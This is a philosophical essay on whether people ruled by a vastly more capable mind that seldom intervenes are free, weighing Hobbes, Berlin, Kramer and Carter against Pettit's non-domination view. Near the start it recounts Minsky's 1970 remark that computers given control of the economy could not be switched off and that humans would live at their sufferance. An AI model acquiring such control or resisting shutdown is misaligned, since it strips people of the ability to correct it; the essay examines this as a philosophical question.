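# Freedom under a far more capable ruler, and whether the concept of freedom should change

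## A ruler that could do anything to its subjects and seldom does

Political freedom, or liberty, is the freedom people have in relation to one another and to those who govern them. Philosophers disagree about what it consists of. On one view, you are free as long as nobody stops you from doing the things you might choose to do. On another, you are not free if somebody has the power to stop you at any moment, even if they don't use it. Among humans, the two views often lead to the same conclusion in practice, because people with unlimited power over others tend to use it sooner or later. They lead to different conclusions when a ruler is far more capable than its subjects and could do anything to them, but almost never interferes.

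Believers in an almighty God hold that they already live under a ruler who could do anything to them and seldom does, and philosophers of religion ask whether such a God dominates the people he made. The philosopher Morgan Luck, in *Freedom, AI and God* (2024), allows even for a God who could intervene in the world but never has and perhaps never will. People who keep animals are in the ruler's position, since a dog has the run of the house because somebody allows it. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, humans live in great comfort among machine Minds far more intelligent than they are.

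Recent writers on the subject tend to start from a remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, that if we're lucky, computers "might decide to keep us as pets." *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article about an early robot in California, reported the remark. Minsky told Darrach that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years off (colleagues thought fifteen more likely), and that its powers would be incalculable some months after that. Darrach's sources expected that by then planners would have given computers nearly complete control of the economy, and generals would have given them military strategy. When Darrach asked why nobody would simply pull the plug, Minsky answered that switching off a system that runs a country's economy is like cutting off the country's food supply.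 Once computers had control, he said, people might never get it back, and "we would survive at their sufferance."

That remark combines two thoughts that are easy to confuse. The word "lucky" concerns how the machines would treat us, while "sufferance" concerns who would decide. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak seems to have had only the treatment in mind when he said, in a line that Luck quotes, that we want to be the family pet and be taken care of all the time. Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, thinks that depending on the machines' sufferance spoils the prospect however well they treat us, because the pets of kind owners are still pets. Whether he is right depends on what freedom is, and examining that disagreement requires a detailed case.

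### The case

Suppose a ruler is a mind, or a group of minds acting together, far more capable than its subjects. It can block any act before a subject completes it, and it can kill anyone. It can also remake anyone, which here means directly changing what a person wants, believes or is like. The subjects cannot resist, and they cannot leave because the ruler's reach is unlimited. They have nobody to appeal to, and they cannot fully understand what the ruler does or why.

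The ruler makes no threats and rarely intervenes. Its subjects work, quarrel, marry, publish, and run their own towns, badly or well. Most of them live and die without the ruler having touched anything in their lives.

Of these features, the subjects' failure to understand their ruler has the least precedent. Tony Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that writers on government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly equal mental abilities, and have had no reason to notice the assumption because it has always been true. A legislature that hands monetary policy to a central bank can watch the bank, judge its results and take the power back. With the kind of ruler supposed here, that relation could be reversed, because the ruler understands its overseers far better than they understand it.

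This problem affects even undemanding tests of authority. On the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account, an authority is legitimate when following it helps people do what they already had reason to do. Subjects could apply that test without understanding the ruler's reasoning, but they would have to check its record, and Rost doubts that they could. A court that could hear complaints against the ruler would also be of limited use to people unable to tell the ruler's bad decisions from its good ones.

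This case is far from anything that has happened, but it lets us keep the ruler's power fixed while removing the risk that it will be used badly. In historical cases the two are mixed. A slave-owner who leaves his slaves alone this year may take to drink, or die and leave them to a crueller heir, so it is hard to say how much of what is wrong with the slaves' position lies in that risk and how much in his owning them at all. However, judgements people have formed about human masters may be poor guides to a master like this one. Sparrow, who is confident about most of this, admits that an all-powerful intelligence guaranteed never to want to act against us strains both our intuitions about liberty and our grasp of what "possible" means.

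The case comes in five variants:

- The ruler never acts. It has all the power described above, has never used any of it, and never will.
- The ruler acts rarely, and for its subjects' good as it judges this. It might stop a war, or it might stop a marriage. It does not ask first, and its idea of their good need not be theirs.
- The ruler could not want to harm its subjects. Its power is undiminished, but its character is such that the wish cannot arise.
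- The subjects hold a working veto or a working exit. They can block what the ruler decides, or get out of its reach, and it cannot override them. This relaxes the original case, in which they could do neither.
- The ruler has once rewritten its subjects' desires. It has left them alone since, and they now do exactly as they like.

Subjects may be unable to tell whether their ruler merely never harms them or is incapable of wanting to, since both rulers can leave identical histories. The subjects of both must be equally free if freedom depends only on what is done to people. If it also depends on what could be done to them, the answers may differ, depending on what "could" means. Sparrow distinguishes a machine that never will want to hurt us from one designed so that it cannot want to, and he argues that only the second might preserve our freedom.

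The word "working" is similarly important, because a veto that the ruler grants and can cancel at will looks more like further leniency than a limit on its power.

### Social freedom and free will

This section is about social freedom, which is freedom in relation to other agents, and not directly about free will. John Stuart Mill made the same distinction in the opening sentence of *On Liberty* (1859). His subject was "Civil, or Social Liberty", meaning the nature and limits of the power that society may rightly exercise over the individual, rather than "the so-called Liberty of the Will". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) describes free will as a significant kind of control over one's own actions. Philosophers who debate it ask whether a person could have done otherwise, and whether the choice really came from her.

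Free will and social freedom can vary separately. A prisoner deciding whether to read or sleep has as much free will as the judge who sentenced him, but very little social freedom. If earlier causes fixed every choice anyone makes, and free will were therefore an illusion, the prisoner would still have less social freedom than his brother outside, and that is the difference political philosophers want to describe.

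Most people who define freedom as the absence of obstacles think an obstacle makes someone unfree only if another person causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) gives two examples. A woman whose neighbour has locked her in at home is unfree to go out as well as unable to. If a snowdrift has blocked her door instead, she is unable to go out but not unfree.

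People confuse social freedom with free will partly because the vocabulary overlaps. Thomas Hobbes, arguing about the will in the 1650s, defined liberty as the absence of impediments outside the agent's own nature, which would pass today as a definition of social freedom. Luck points out that free will is at most a precondition of the control that matters for social freedom. A prisoner has free will without being socially free. So God's gift of free will is not enough to make his subjects socially free, though some religious traditions do regard that gift as a degree of control.

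The question of political freedom meets the question of free will when a ruler has rewritten its subjects' desires. Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, held that if some other being determined a person's will, then the act is that being's and "is solely imputed to him". A ruler that rewrites desires comes close to doing this, though perhaps only close. Reid was writing about the cause of a particular choice, and a ruler that altered someone's tastes thirty years ago did not produce her choice of breakfast today. Still, she may have reason to doubt both that she is free of the ruler and that her choices are her own.

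### Interference, uncontrolled power and domination

The argument over the ruler depends on three terms, which the political philosopher Philip Pettit defines in *Domination and Subordination* (2026). Pettit is the leading defender of the view that freedom requires the absence of domination, but people who reject that view can use his definitions.

One agent interferes with another by removing, replacing or misrepresenting the other's options, or by credibly threatening to do so. If a teenager means to go to a party, her father removes that option by locking the door. He replaces it if he arranges that going will cost her a month's allowance, because a party at that price is a different option. He misrepresents it if he falsely tells her that the hosts have cancelled. He also interferes if he believably warns her that he will do any of these things. Some theorists are stricter and count only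 the removal of an option. On Pettit's wider definition a credible threat is interference, so the ruler in this case must make none. If it went about reminding people of what it could do to them, it would no longer be a ruler that seldom acts.

Uncontrolled power is the power to interfere with someone who cannot check it. A tenant lives under such power if her landlord can evict her on any day, for any reason or none. If she had a fixed lease and a tribunal that enforced it, she could check the landlord's power, even if the landlord's character stayed the same. Older writers called uncontrolled power "arbitrary", which has caused confusion because it suggests that the interference would be capricious or unjust. Pettit means only that the power is unchecked, and an unchecked ruler could have excellent reasons for everything it did.

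Domination is being subject to another agent's uncontrolled power, whether or not the other agent uses it. Pettit's example is an employee whose employer could fire her for speaking out for or against the government. During an election, the employer lets her say what she likes. Nobody interferes with her, but she speaks only with the employer's permission, which could have been withheld. *Digital Domination* (2025), a paper on liberty as the absence of domination, borrows Pettit's image of a doorkeeper to make the same point. Open doors are not enough for freedom if a doorkeeper can shut, jam or hide one with little consequence to himself.

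The definition implies that a person can be dominated without knowing it. If the employee's boss could have dismissed her for her opinions, she was dominated all along, even if she learns this only after she retires. A ruler can likewise dominate subjects who have never heard of it. On Pettit's account, the dominator does have to know of its power, because someone unaware of having the means to interfere is not really able to. The dominator also has to be an agent. Bad weather and disease can ruin a life as thoroughly as any tyrant, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), they dominate people only metaphorically, since a complaint of domination is a complaint against somebody.

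That encyclopedia entry also defines domination as holding illegitimate power, which makes it unjust by definition. That definition is unhelpful here, because whether the ruler's power is unjust is part of the dispute. If domination is simply the power to interfere at will, a ruler dominates its subjects even if it never interferes, or does so rarely and for their good. It is less clear whether a ruler that could not want to harm its subjects dominates them, because there are some things it cannot will. But calling the subjects dominated only describes who holds the power, so someone could agree that they are dominated and still deny that this makes them less free.

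### The two questions

Are such subjects free? And does the answer, whichever it is, depend on giving the word a new meaning?

The second question, whether the concept of freedom should change, matters because the subjects can count as free or unfree depending on the definition chosen. If freedom means getting what one wants, a ruler that rewrites desires can make everybody free. If it means the absence of any power that might conceivably be used against one, it is doubtful that anyone has ever been free. Neither result would tell the subjects much about their situation. On the other hand, people developed their ideas of freedom in dealings with other people, whom they could usually understand and sometimes overthrow. The word "free", as used until now, may have no settled application to those who live under a ruler like this one, and somebody may have to decide what it should mean there.

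## Freedom as not being interfered with

If being free just means being left alone, the subjects of a ruler that seldom acts have a great deal of freedom, and the ruler's power over them takes none of it away. Thomas Hobbes argued for something close to this in *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, the twenty-first chapter of *Leviathan* (1651). He defined liberty as the absence of external impediments, and applied the definition to a river held in by its banks as well as to a man in chains. For Hobbes, a free man is someone who is not hindered from doing what he wants to do and has the strength and wit to do.

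This definition leaves out who rules and how much power they have, and Hobbes concluded that liberty is compatible with unlimited sovereign power. In his view, subjects are at liberty wherever the sovereign has made no rule, even though the sovereign keeps the power of life and death over them. Hobbes's examples were buying and selling, choosing a home, a diet and a trade, and bringing up one's children as one thinks fit. Lucca had the word LIBERTAS on its turrets, but Hobbes denied that a private citizen had any more liberty there than in Constantinople.

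Hobbes also thought that acting out of fear was compatible with being free. A man who throws his goods into the sea because he is afraid the ship will sink does so willingly, and so does a man who pays a debt only to stay out of prison. Human sovereigns govern mostly through fear of this kind. Hobbes called their laws artificial chains, which are easy to break but hold because breaking them is dangerous. The ruler imagined here could make its laws impossible to break by blocking any act before a subject completes it. It could therefore take away even the bodily liberty that Hobbes thought his contemporaries obviously had, but its subjects still have that liberty as long as it does not use this power.

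Hobbes also held that a sovereign cannot wrong a subject, because the subject has authorised everything the sovereign does. In his view, King David wronged God but not Uriah when he had the innocent Uriah killed. This claim does not carry over to this ruler, because nobody has authorised it to rule. Hobbes also said that a captive in bonds owes his captor nothing and may escape by any means he can. So someone could accept his account of liberty, agree that the subjects are free, and still deny that the ruler has any right to its position.

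The best-known modern statement of the view is Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969), first given as a lecture in 1958. Berlin's "negative" liberty is the area within which a person can act without obstruction by other people. Natural obstacles such as snowdrifts don't reduce it, and it does not depend on what the person wants (otherwise a prisoner could free himself by losing interest in the outside world). Berlin noted that this kind of liberty is compatible with some sorts of autocracy, because it is concerned with "the area of control, not with its source", that is, with how much a government interferes rather than who governs. A democracy might take away many liberties that a "liberal-minded despot" would leave alone. The despot might be unjust and care little for order or knowledge, but if he curbs his subjects less than most regimes do, he meets Mill's standard for liberty.

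Berlin did not recommend despotism. He allowed that self-government may on the whole protect liberties better, and that the wish to govern oneself may be as deep as the wish for room to act. He also noted that liberals such as Benjamin Constant, the French opponent of the Jacobins, wanted a guarantee that nobody would invade certain liberties. A despot's subjects may be very free now but lack that guarantee, and Berlin's definition is little help in deciding whether it matters that the despot could later change his mind. More recent defenders of negative freedom have tried to count possible future interference when measuring how free someone is.

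### Counting what people could do

Garnett (2022), in *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty*, traces a line from Hobbes to three contemporary philosophers, Hillel Steiner, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer. They defend pure negative freedom, the view that other people make you unfree to do something only if they would physically prevent you from doing it. They are stricter than Hobbes about keeping a person's wants out of the definition of freedom. Carter and Kramer (2008), in *How Changes in One's Preferences Can Affect One's Freedom*, write that liberals have generally thought a person's desire to do something is irrelevant to whether he is free to do it, and that the pure negative view is the starkest version of this position.

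The theory has two parts. One concerns specific freedoms, such as the freedom to leave this room at noon. You either have a specific freedom or you don't, depending on what would happen if you tried to exercise it. Moen (2020), in *The Republican Dilemma*, illustrates this with an example from Steiner. You are in a room with an open door, and somebody outside will lock it if you get up to go. Even if you sit there contentedly all evening and the door is never locked, you are unfree to leave, because your leaving and their locking the door cannot both happen, and the locking would come first.

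This answers a common complaint about freedom as non-interference, that it makes freedom depend only on what people actually do to each other. The person outside the door has made you unfree without doing anything all evening.

The other part concerns overall freedom, which comes in degrees and depends on how many combinations of actions are open to you. *Domination and Freedom* (Boccacci 2023) illustrates why combinations matter with a highwayman who demands your money or your life. You can still keep either one, but not both. If it ignored combinations, a theory that counts only prevention would have trouble with threats, since a person under threat can usually still do the forbidden thing. Pettit objects in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* that making an option more burdensome, or deceiving someone about it, reduces their freedom even if it removes nothing. Defenders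 of the pure negative view reply that an added burden does remove something, the combination of taking the option and avoiding the burden.

Combinations of actions extend into the future, and nobody knows for certain what other people will do, so each combination counts in proportion to the chance that others won't prevent it. Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, specify that this means the chance of prevention if the person tries. They borrow the philosopher Joel Feinberg's comparison of a person's liberties to a railway network, where one branch may lead to a main line with many further branches and another to a siding. Other people's readiness to block a route affects how free you are now, even if you never take that route. In *Liberal vs. Republican Notions of Freedom*, Shnayderman likewise argues that our freedom today depends on today's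 probability of later interference, whether or not the interference ever comes.

In an invented example, a subject of the ruler faces three yes-or-no choices: whether to move to another town, whether to publish a book, and whether to organise against the ruler. That gives her 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible courses of action, four of which include organising. How free she is depends on what the ruler would do if she organised.

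| If she organised, the ruler would | Courses open to her, weighted by probability |
|---|---|
| certainly block it | 4 of 8 |
| block it with a probability of 1% | 4 + (4 × 0.99) = 7.96 of 8 |
| never block it | 8 of 8 |
| allow it, but then stop her publishing | 6 of 8 |

The last row works like the highwayman's demand. She can organise or publish, but not both, because the two of the eight courses that combine them are closed.

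In every row, the ruler may never have interfered. If nobody has ever tried to organise, a ruler that would certainly block it has interfered as often as one that would never block it, yet the first has closed half of its subject's courses of action. A ruler can be inactive because it objects to very little or because its subjects very rarely do what it objects to. Its subjects have nearly every course open to them only in the first case. A ruler determined to stay in power closes some courses even if it never acts.

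The table is a better guide to whether the ruler reduces freedom than to how much. If the subject had a thousand other yes-or-no choices, blocking her from organising would still close exactly half of her courses of action, because each course comes in a version with organising and a version without. Blocking her from wearing a green hat would also close half. Kramer deals with this by giving more weight to important liberties, according to Boccacci, while Carter prefers to leave judgements of importance out of the measurement.

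Small probabilities can also add up. Suppose the subject has a hundred occasions to organise over her life, and the ruler has an independent 1% chance of blocking each attempt. She would typically make about fifty attempts, and the chance that none is blocked is only about 60%. So a ruler that hardly ever blocks any particular act could make a long political career rather uncertain.

The subjects' freedom differs across the five variants of the case when we ask what the ruler would do. "The ruler never acts" could mean that the ruler would allow anything, or that its subjects will never do what it would stop. A ruler that could not want to harm its subjects might still block every attempt to replace it if it believed that losing it would be a disaster for them. It would then be closing half of the courses in the table out of kindness. A subject with a working veto could reopen them by stopping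 the ruler from blocking her.

A ruler that acts rarely, and for its subjects' good, may even increase their freedom. *Freedom and Actual Interference* (Goldwater, 2020) defends the view of freedom as non-interference against the charge that it must treat every law as a loss of freedom. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour takes away the freedom to drive faster, but it protects drivers from collisions, which would take away far more. Likewise, a ruler that stops a war removes the option of fighting it but preserves the options of the people it would have killed. Stopping a marriage is harder to defend this way, because the couple lose an option they wanted and may not gain any others.

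The subjects therefore have a good claim to be free, and possibly to be freer than the citizens of a democracy with many laws and a high murder rate. But this claim depends on the ruler's dispositions, and holds only if there are few things it would stop.

### The gentle giant

In *The Quality of Freedom* (2003), Kramer imagines a giant born in a village, strong and intelligent enough to make everyone else obey him. The giant has no wish to do so. He loathes company and goes off to live alone in the hills. As Moen reports the example, Kramer puts the probability that the giant will interfere with anyone at "effectively zero". The villagers know what he could do to them but live without fear. Kramer thinks it would be odd to call them unfree, and he concludes that power reduces freedom through its probable use, not its possession.

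The intellectual historian Quentin Skinner, who shares Pettit's view of freedom, accepts the consequence that Kramer finds odd. Skinner writes that the community is "wholly enslaved" if the giant could interfere at will and with impunity. Pettit likewise holds that people can dominate others without wishing to, since the others depend on them whether they like it or not. In his recent work on domination, Pettit's model of an unfree person is the slave in Roman law, who is unfree however much latitude the master allows.

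Moen asks the republicans what the villagers would gain from protection. If they set up institutions that could restrain the giant, none of them could do anything they couldn't do before. The giant could do less, and so could the villagers, because they would have to spend time and effort maintaining the institutions. Skinner must hold that this village has gone from slavery to freedom. Moen doubts that Pettit can consistently agree. Pettit elsewhere requires only enough protection for people to look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference, and the villagers seem able to do that already.

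Republicans can reply that this misses the point of the institutions. The villagers' options used to depend on what the giant felt like doing, and now they don't. That is a real difference between the two villages, but someone who measures freedom by what people can do will ask why it makes the villagers freer, given that the giant was never going to feel like doing anything else. Boccacci quotes an example from the philosopher Boudewijn de Bruin. Tania stands in front of the lift in Sue's building, in a country without working laws, and could keep Sue from going home, but she always steps aside. Sue can do the same things as she could if Tania did not exist, and the two sides disagree about whether she is less free.

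Carter and Shnayderman argue that it is absurd to treat the mere possibility of interference as making people unfree. They describe a man who takes a nap while his wife, who could easily stab him with a kitchen knife, is in the house. On that view, he would be unfree to take the nap, and nobody would be free to do anything. Their main target is a theory that condemns all easily possible interference. Pettit's theory avoids this result because the wife could not kill her husband with impunity. The ruler could interfere with impunity, since nobody could punish the ruler. A republican can therefore call the sleeping husband free and the ruler's subjects unfree without contradiction.

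Kramer's giant has gone away, and his neighbours understand him well enough to be sure that he'll stay away. The ruler is still there, and sometimes acts for reasons its subjects cannot follow. Kramer can stipulate that the probability of interference is effectively zero, but the subjects would have to estimate it. On the pure negative view, their ignorance does not make them less free. If the ruler would never in fact block them, every course is open to them, even if they spend their lives worrying.

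Their ignorance can still make their freedom less useful. In Boccacci's example, a slave can have lunch now and coffee later, or coffee now and lunch later. She gets 5 units of benefit from lunch now and 15 from coffee later, for a total of 20. The other order gives her 7 from coffee and 10 from lunch, for a total of 17. But her master may call her away before the second item. On these figures, she should have coffee first if she thinks the chance of that is above 60%. She needs a fair idea of the chance to choose well, and she can't get one if her master is unpredictable. Subjects with a quiet ruler would seldom face such a high chance of interference. They could usually plan on the ruler doing nothing, though they would have little warning if it was about to act.

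Boccacci uses such cases to propose a compromise. He concedes to the liberals that domination need not reduce the amount of freedom anyone has, and may even increase it. A slave with a generous master, for example, may be able to do more than she could if she were freed without skills or money. But he thinks her freedom is worth less. It cannot give her the status of a free citizen, because she has it only by her master's permission. It may also do less for her self-respect and independence of mind, for instance if she gradually adopts her master's religion out of admiration and deference. On this view, the ruler's subjects could have plenty of freedom and still have grounds to complain that it is worth less.

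That is a sensible description of the human cases, but parts of it depend on psychology that may not apply here. Villagers who rarely think about their ruler may not grow deferential. The point about status still holds, because it depends on people's standing, not their feelings. Harbour, in *Non-domination and pure negative liberty* (2012), is less willing to compromise. He agrees that domination is sometimes compatible with negative liberty but insists that people under domination lose liberty. He thinks neither Pettit's theory nor Carter and Kramer's explains the loss.

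In *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?* (2008), Carter explains that he and Kramer were criticising the republicans' account of what freedom means, not their political proposals. He could therefore say that the ruler's subjects are free and still oppose domination by supporting every available check on the ruler. A believer in negative freedom has an obvious reason to want such checks if the chance of interference is uncertain and the possible interference is enormous.

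### Whether a master interferes all the time

Both sides of the argument over the giant accept that a master could leave his slaves entirely alone, but Goldwater denies it. Republicans often cite a "lucky slave", whose kindly master lets him do whatever he likes, to show that someone can be unfree without being interfered with. According to Goldwater, no such slave could exist, so the example cannot count against freedom as non-interference.

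Goldwater starts with a prisoner who sits still in his cell. The walls interfere with the prisoner even though he never touches them. If they interfered only when he pushed against them, he could free himself by not moving. Goldwater thinks laws work the same way. If a city forbids white houses, homeowners are unfree to paint their houses white even before anyone enforces the ban, and people who never break the law are still unfree to do what it forbids.

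Goldwater argues that a wall actually interferes with a prisoner even if he never pushes against it, because its resistance is a property it has now, just as a glass is fragile while it sits safely on a shelf. Only the prisoner's attempt to walk out is merely possible. Goldwater thinks Carter and Kramer conceded too much when they agreed that the lucky slave might suffer no actual interference and relied on the probability that he would suffer some later.

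Goldwater then asks what the kindly master would do if the slave wanted to take a job elsewhere, keep his children from being sold, or stop being a slave. A master who would allow all of this no longer has a slave, and one who would refuse is already interfering, as the wall does. The lucky slave seems possible only because we imagine him wanting nothing that his master would forbid. Slavery is also a legal institution, and the law constrains the slave whatever his master wants. The master may permit him to break that law, but this makes him no freer, just as a Mafia boss's permission to commit murder makes no one freer.

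This argument works well against a ruler determined to stay in power. If the ruler would stop any attempt to organise, it interferes with its subjects every day, as a wall would, even if it last acted three centuries ago. Goldwater would call this actual interference and Steiner would call it prevention that an attempt would trigger, but both would agree that the subjects are unfree to organise.

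Suppose a ruler makes no demands and would let its subjects organise, denounce it, ignore it, and build defences against it. The legal half of Goldwater's argument then no longer applies, because the ruler has issued no laws and needs no one's help to stay powerful. A human master, by contrast, relies on other people to uphold slavery. As Moen points out, they would stop a slave from voting or running for office even if his master had no objection.

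The other half concerns whether the subjects could stop being subjects. A slave who asks for his release wants to do things that others now keep him from doing. The ruler's subjects can already do all such things. If they asked the ruler to give up its power, it might refuse, but refusing to give up a power is different from stopping somebody from doing something.

In the original case the subjects cannot leave, which could mean two things. If the ruler would bring back anyone who left, then it does make a demand after all, and it closes off a course of action just as it would by blocking organisers. If the subjects cannot leave only because the ruler's power extends everywhere, then nothing prevents them from travelling as far as they like, although they remain within its power wherever they go.

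Goldwater's remarks about prison guards support this reading. Guards standing in a ring around a prisoner interfere with him as much as walls would. If they choose to let him through, however, he is as free to go as a prisoner whose bars are loose enough to squeeze between. Unlike a wall, a guard can be strong enough to stop someone without being disposed to do so. The ruler with no demands likewise has the strength to stop its subjects but lacks the disposition, and Goldwater's comparison with fragile glass depends on the disposition.

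In a note, however, he considers wives and employees who have equal legal rights but whom a husband or employer may dominate in other ways. He suggests that anyone who thinks them unfree can classify whatever dominates them as an ongoing interference. A critic of the ruler could likewise hold that its unused power interferes with the subjects simply by existing. Every ruler that is objectionable under freedom as non-domination would then be objectionable under freedom as non-interference too, but only because the critic had widened "interference" to include the power to interfere. On a narrower meaning, the subjects of a ruler that makes no demands are free, and a critic who disagrees needs an argument against the power itself.

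## Freedom as not being at another's mercy

Philip Pettit's argument against the power itself starts with a slave whose kindly master leaves him alone. Most people would still call this slave unfree. If they are right, a person can be unfree even when no one interferes with him. Pettit thinks the slave is unfree because he depends on his master's will. He does what he likes only because his master lets him, and the master could stop letting him on any day.

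Pettit takes the example from ancient Rome, where a master was called *dominus*, a slave *servus*, and the relationship between them *dominatio*. A free person, or *liber*, could choose as he wished in a standard range of matters, with the law's protection and regardless of what anyone else wanted him to do. A slave had no such protection. Pettit explains in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* that the *liber* was simply the citizen. Freedom was therefore a status, rather like being married, and did not depend on how many things a person could do. Cicero wrote that liberty isn't liberty unless it is equal throughout.

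Pettit's modern examples have the same structure. The law may give a husband powers over his wife that he would never use and would rather not have. Even so, she can do as she pleases only because he wants her to be able to. Luck cites another of Pettit's examples, in which a rider gives a horse free rein. The horse picks the path only as long as the rider leaves the reins slack.

The ruler's subjects resemble the slave but have fewer ways out. A Roman slave might run away, buy his freedom, or pass to an heir who released him. The subjects in the original case can't escape and have nobody else to turn to. If the slave is unfree because he lives at his master's mercy, they seem no freer.

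### From "arbitrary" to "uncontrolled"

Sparrow quotes the three conditions for domination that Pettit gave in *Republicanism* (1997). One party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. The words "certain choices" allow domination to be partial. An employer may dominate her staff in what they say about politics but not in whom they marry. The ruler, by contrast, can interfere in every choice its subjects have.

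Pettit wrote that interference is "on an arbitrary basis" if the interferer chooses it without reference to the interests or opinions of the people affected. Interference that isn't arbitrary is "forced to track" their interests and ideas. A ruler that always acts for its subjects' good therefore still interferes arbitrarily if nothing forces it to track their interests. A kindly master who considers his slave's interests does so because he feels like it, and nothing would happen to him if he stopped.

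Pettit later replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled", partly because the older word made people think of unjust acts. Another reason, as Moen explains in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality* (2023), is that people call an act arbitrary when it breaks an established rule, but a master can follow every established rule and still dominate his slaves.

The newer term also explains why some interference leaves people free. Moen describes an example of Pettit's in which a man gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard and tells her to return it only on twenty-four hours' notice. When he asks for it back, she refuses to return it until the twenty-four hours are up. On the pure negative view, she makes him unfree to have a drink that evening. Pettit thinks she doesn't, because she is following his instructions and he can make sure that she doesn't interfere in any other way.

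Now suppose she had taken the key without being asked, because she thought he drank too much. She would then have dominated him, even if the evening had gone exactly the same way. A ruler that stops a war without asking its subjects is like the friend in this second case. On Pettit's account, it still dominates them even if most would have voted to stop the war, because its act would match their wishes only by luck.

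Pettit thinks a well-run democracy is like the first friend. Its laws coerce people, but the people control the laws. Goldwater rejects this and counts the laws as interference that protects people from worse interference. Moen doubts that Pettit has kept moral judgement out of his definition. Pettit requires the government to serve interests that citizens who treat one another as equals could avow in public without embarrassment, and it seems difficult to identify those interests without making moral judgements. This is a real problem when deciding whether a democracy controls its government in the right way, but it matters less here because the subjects have no control over the ruler.

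Domination also comes in degrees. Pettit says the degree depends partly on whether the power is a passing opportunity, like a mugger's, or a lasting advantage, and on how much the dominator would risk by using it. The ruler has a permanent advantage and risks nothing by using it, so on both counts it dominates its subjects about as much as possible. But Pettit also includes how "psychologically congenial" the dominator finds intrusion. By that measure, a ruler that found interference repugnant would be somewhat less able to interfere, and so would dominate its subjects somewhat less. The size of that reduction becomes important if the ruler is perfectly good.

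### The eyeball test

Nobody is completely safe from other people, so Pettit has to say how much protection is enough. He and Quentin Skinner require only that nobody can interfere with impunity. The political theorist Keith Dowding objects, in a remark that Moen reports, that people often get away with breaking the law. If freedom required perfect law enforcement, nobody would be free.

By Pettit's eyeball test, people have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without having good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere with them. Because the test concerns reasons rather than feelings, timid people can be free even if they can't meet anyone's gaze, and staring down a master isn't enough to make someone free. Someone who flatters a rich aunt in the hope of a legacy may have good reason to defer to her, but this doesn't count because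 the reason isn't her power to interfere with him.

The protection has to cover what Pettit calls the basic liberties, such as speech, religion, association, movement and choice of work. Everyone must be able to exercise a basic liberty at the same time, so driving on whichever side of the road one likes doesn't count. Citizens can pass the test despite large differences in wealth. One may travel by private plane and another by bus, provided that neither is at the other's mercy. The law doesn't have to supply all the protection. Pettit allows that social norms, or the prospect of being slighted or ostracised, may be enough to stop the rich from using some of their power.

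Critics reply that even this protection depends on other people's wills. Moen cites Matthew Kramer and the philosopher Thomas Simpson, who point out that courts and police protect people only if officials are willing to do their jobs, and that the norms behind these institutions can change. On this view, even the citizens of the best-run republic are at one another's mercy. Pettit and his fellow republican Frank Lovett answer that in a vigilant society no group could coordinate well enough to take over the legal institutions. A great many people would have to turn against a citizen together, whereas the ruler's subjects depend on one mind or on a group of minds that already act together.

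It is less clear whether the subjects fail the eyeball test, because that depends on what counts as a good reason for fear. If only a serious chance of harm counts, the subjects of a ruler that never acts pass the test, as do the neighbours of Kramer's giant. If the ruler's power to ruin them is reason enough, they fail even if that power is never used.

Pettit's remarks about ostracism suggest a third possibility. If a rich man would lose his friends by bullying his tenants, the tenants have some protection that doesn't depend on his good nature, even if no law stops him. The ruler doesn't need its subjects' company or good opinion, so only its own character restrains it, as with the kindly master. On this reading, the subjects fail the test because their safety, however great, comes only from the ruler.

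### Wanting less and flattering more

Someone who defines freedom as non-interference could accept all of this as an account of security or status and still deny that it concerns freedom. Pettit tried to answer that objection in a 2011 article, *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference*, arguing that anyone who accepts Isaiah Berlin's reason for rejecting Hobbes's view of freedom should also reject Berlin's.

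The first step in the argument comes from Berlin. Hobbes held that a locked tennis court makes someone unfree to play only if he wants to play. On that view, a prisoner could free himself by losing interest in the outside world, so Berlin concluded that a free person needs every door to be open, including those he doesn't want to go through.

Pettit's second step has the same form as the first. If freedom only requires that nobody actually hinders you, then someone who lives with a bully can become free by flattering him until he stops. Pettit calls this "liberation by ingratiation" and finds it as absurd as calling a contented prisoner free. He argues that if you can't free yourself by changing what you want, you shouldn't be able to free yourself by changing what the bully wants. On his view, your options must be open whatever you or anyone else prefers.

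| Freedom as | You are unfree in a choice if | Can you free yourself by wanting less? | Can you free yourself by flattery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| getting what you want (Hobbes) | something prevents you from taking the option you prefer | Yes | Yes, if the flattery gets you what you want |
| non-interference (Berlin) | someone interferes with any of the options | No | Yes, according to Pettit |
| non-domination (Pettit) | someone has uncontrolled power over any of the options | No | No |

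Kramer denies that the theory of non-interference has this result. In an example that Moen retells, a bully named Barry stops Ernest from eating an apple, then lets him eat it after Ernest curries favour with him for a while. Pettit would say that, on the theory of non-interference, Ernest has gained a freedom by grovelling. Kramer replies that Ernest has gained no freedom. From the start, Ernest was unfree to eat the apple immediately but free to eat it after some grovelling, so by grovelling he used a freedom he already had.

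Barry has also reduced Ernest's overall freedom, which depends on the combinations of actions open to him. If we consider only whether Ernest grovels and whether he eats the apple later, there are four combinations, and without Barry he could choose any of them. Barry leaves him three, because Ernest can no longer eat the apple without grovelling. Grovelling doesn't restore that option. So a theory of non-interference can explain what is wrong with having to flatter people, since the need to do so is itself a restriction.

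This is a good answer to the charge that flattery liberates people, but it doesn't cover what happens once the flattery has worked. Suppose Ernest grovels once and Barry becomes devoted to him for life, so that Ernest can eat apples whenever he likes without grovelling again. On Kramer's view, Ernest now seems as free as he would be if Barry did not exist, while on Pettit's view he is still at Barry's mercy. They disagree about the reformed bully for the same reason they disagree about the gentle giant, and counting combinations doesn't settle the disagreement.

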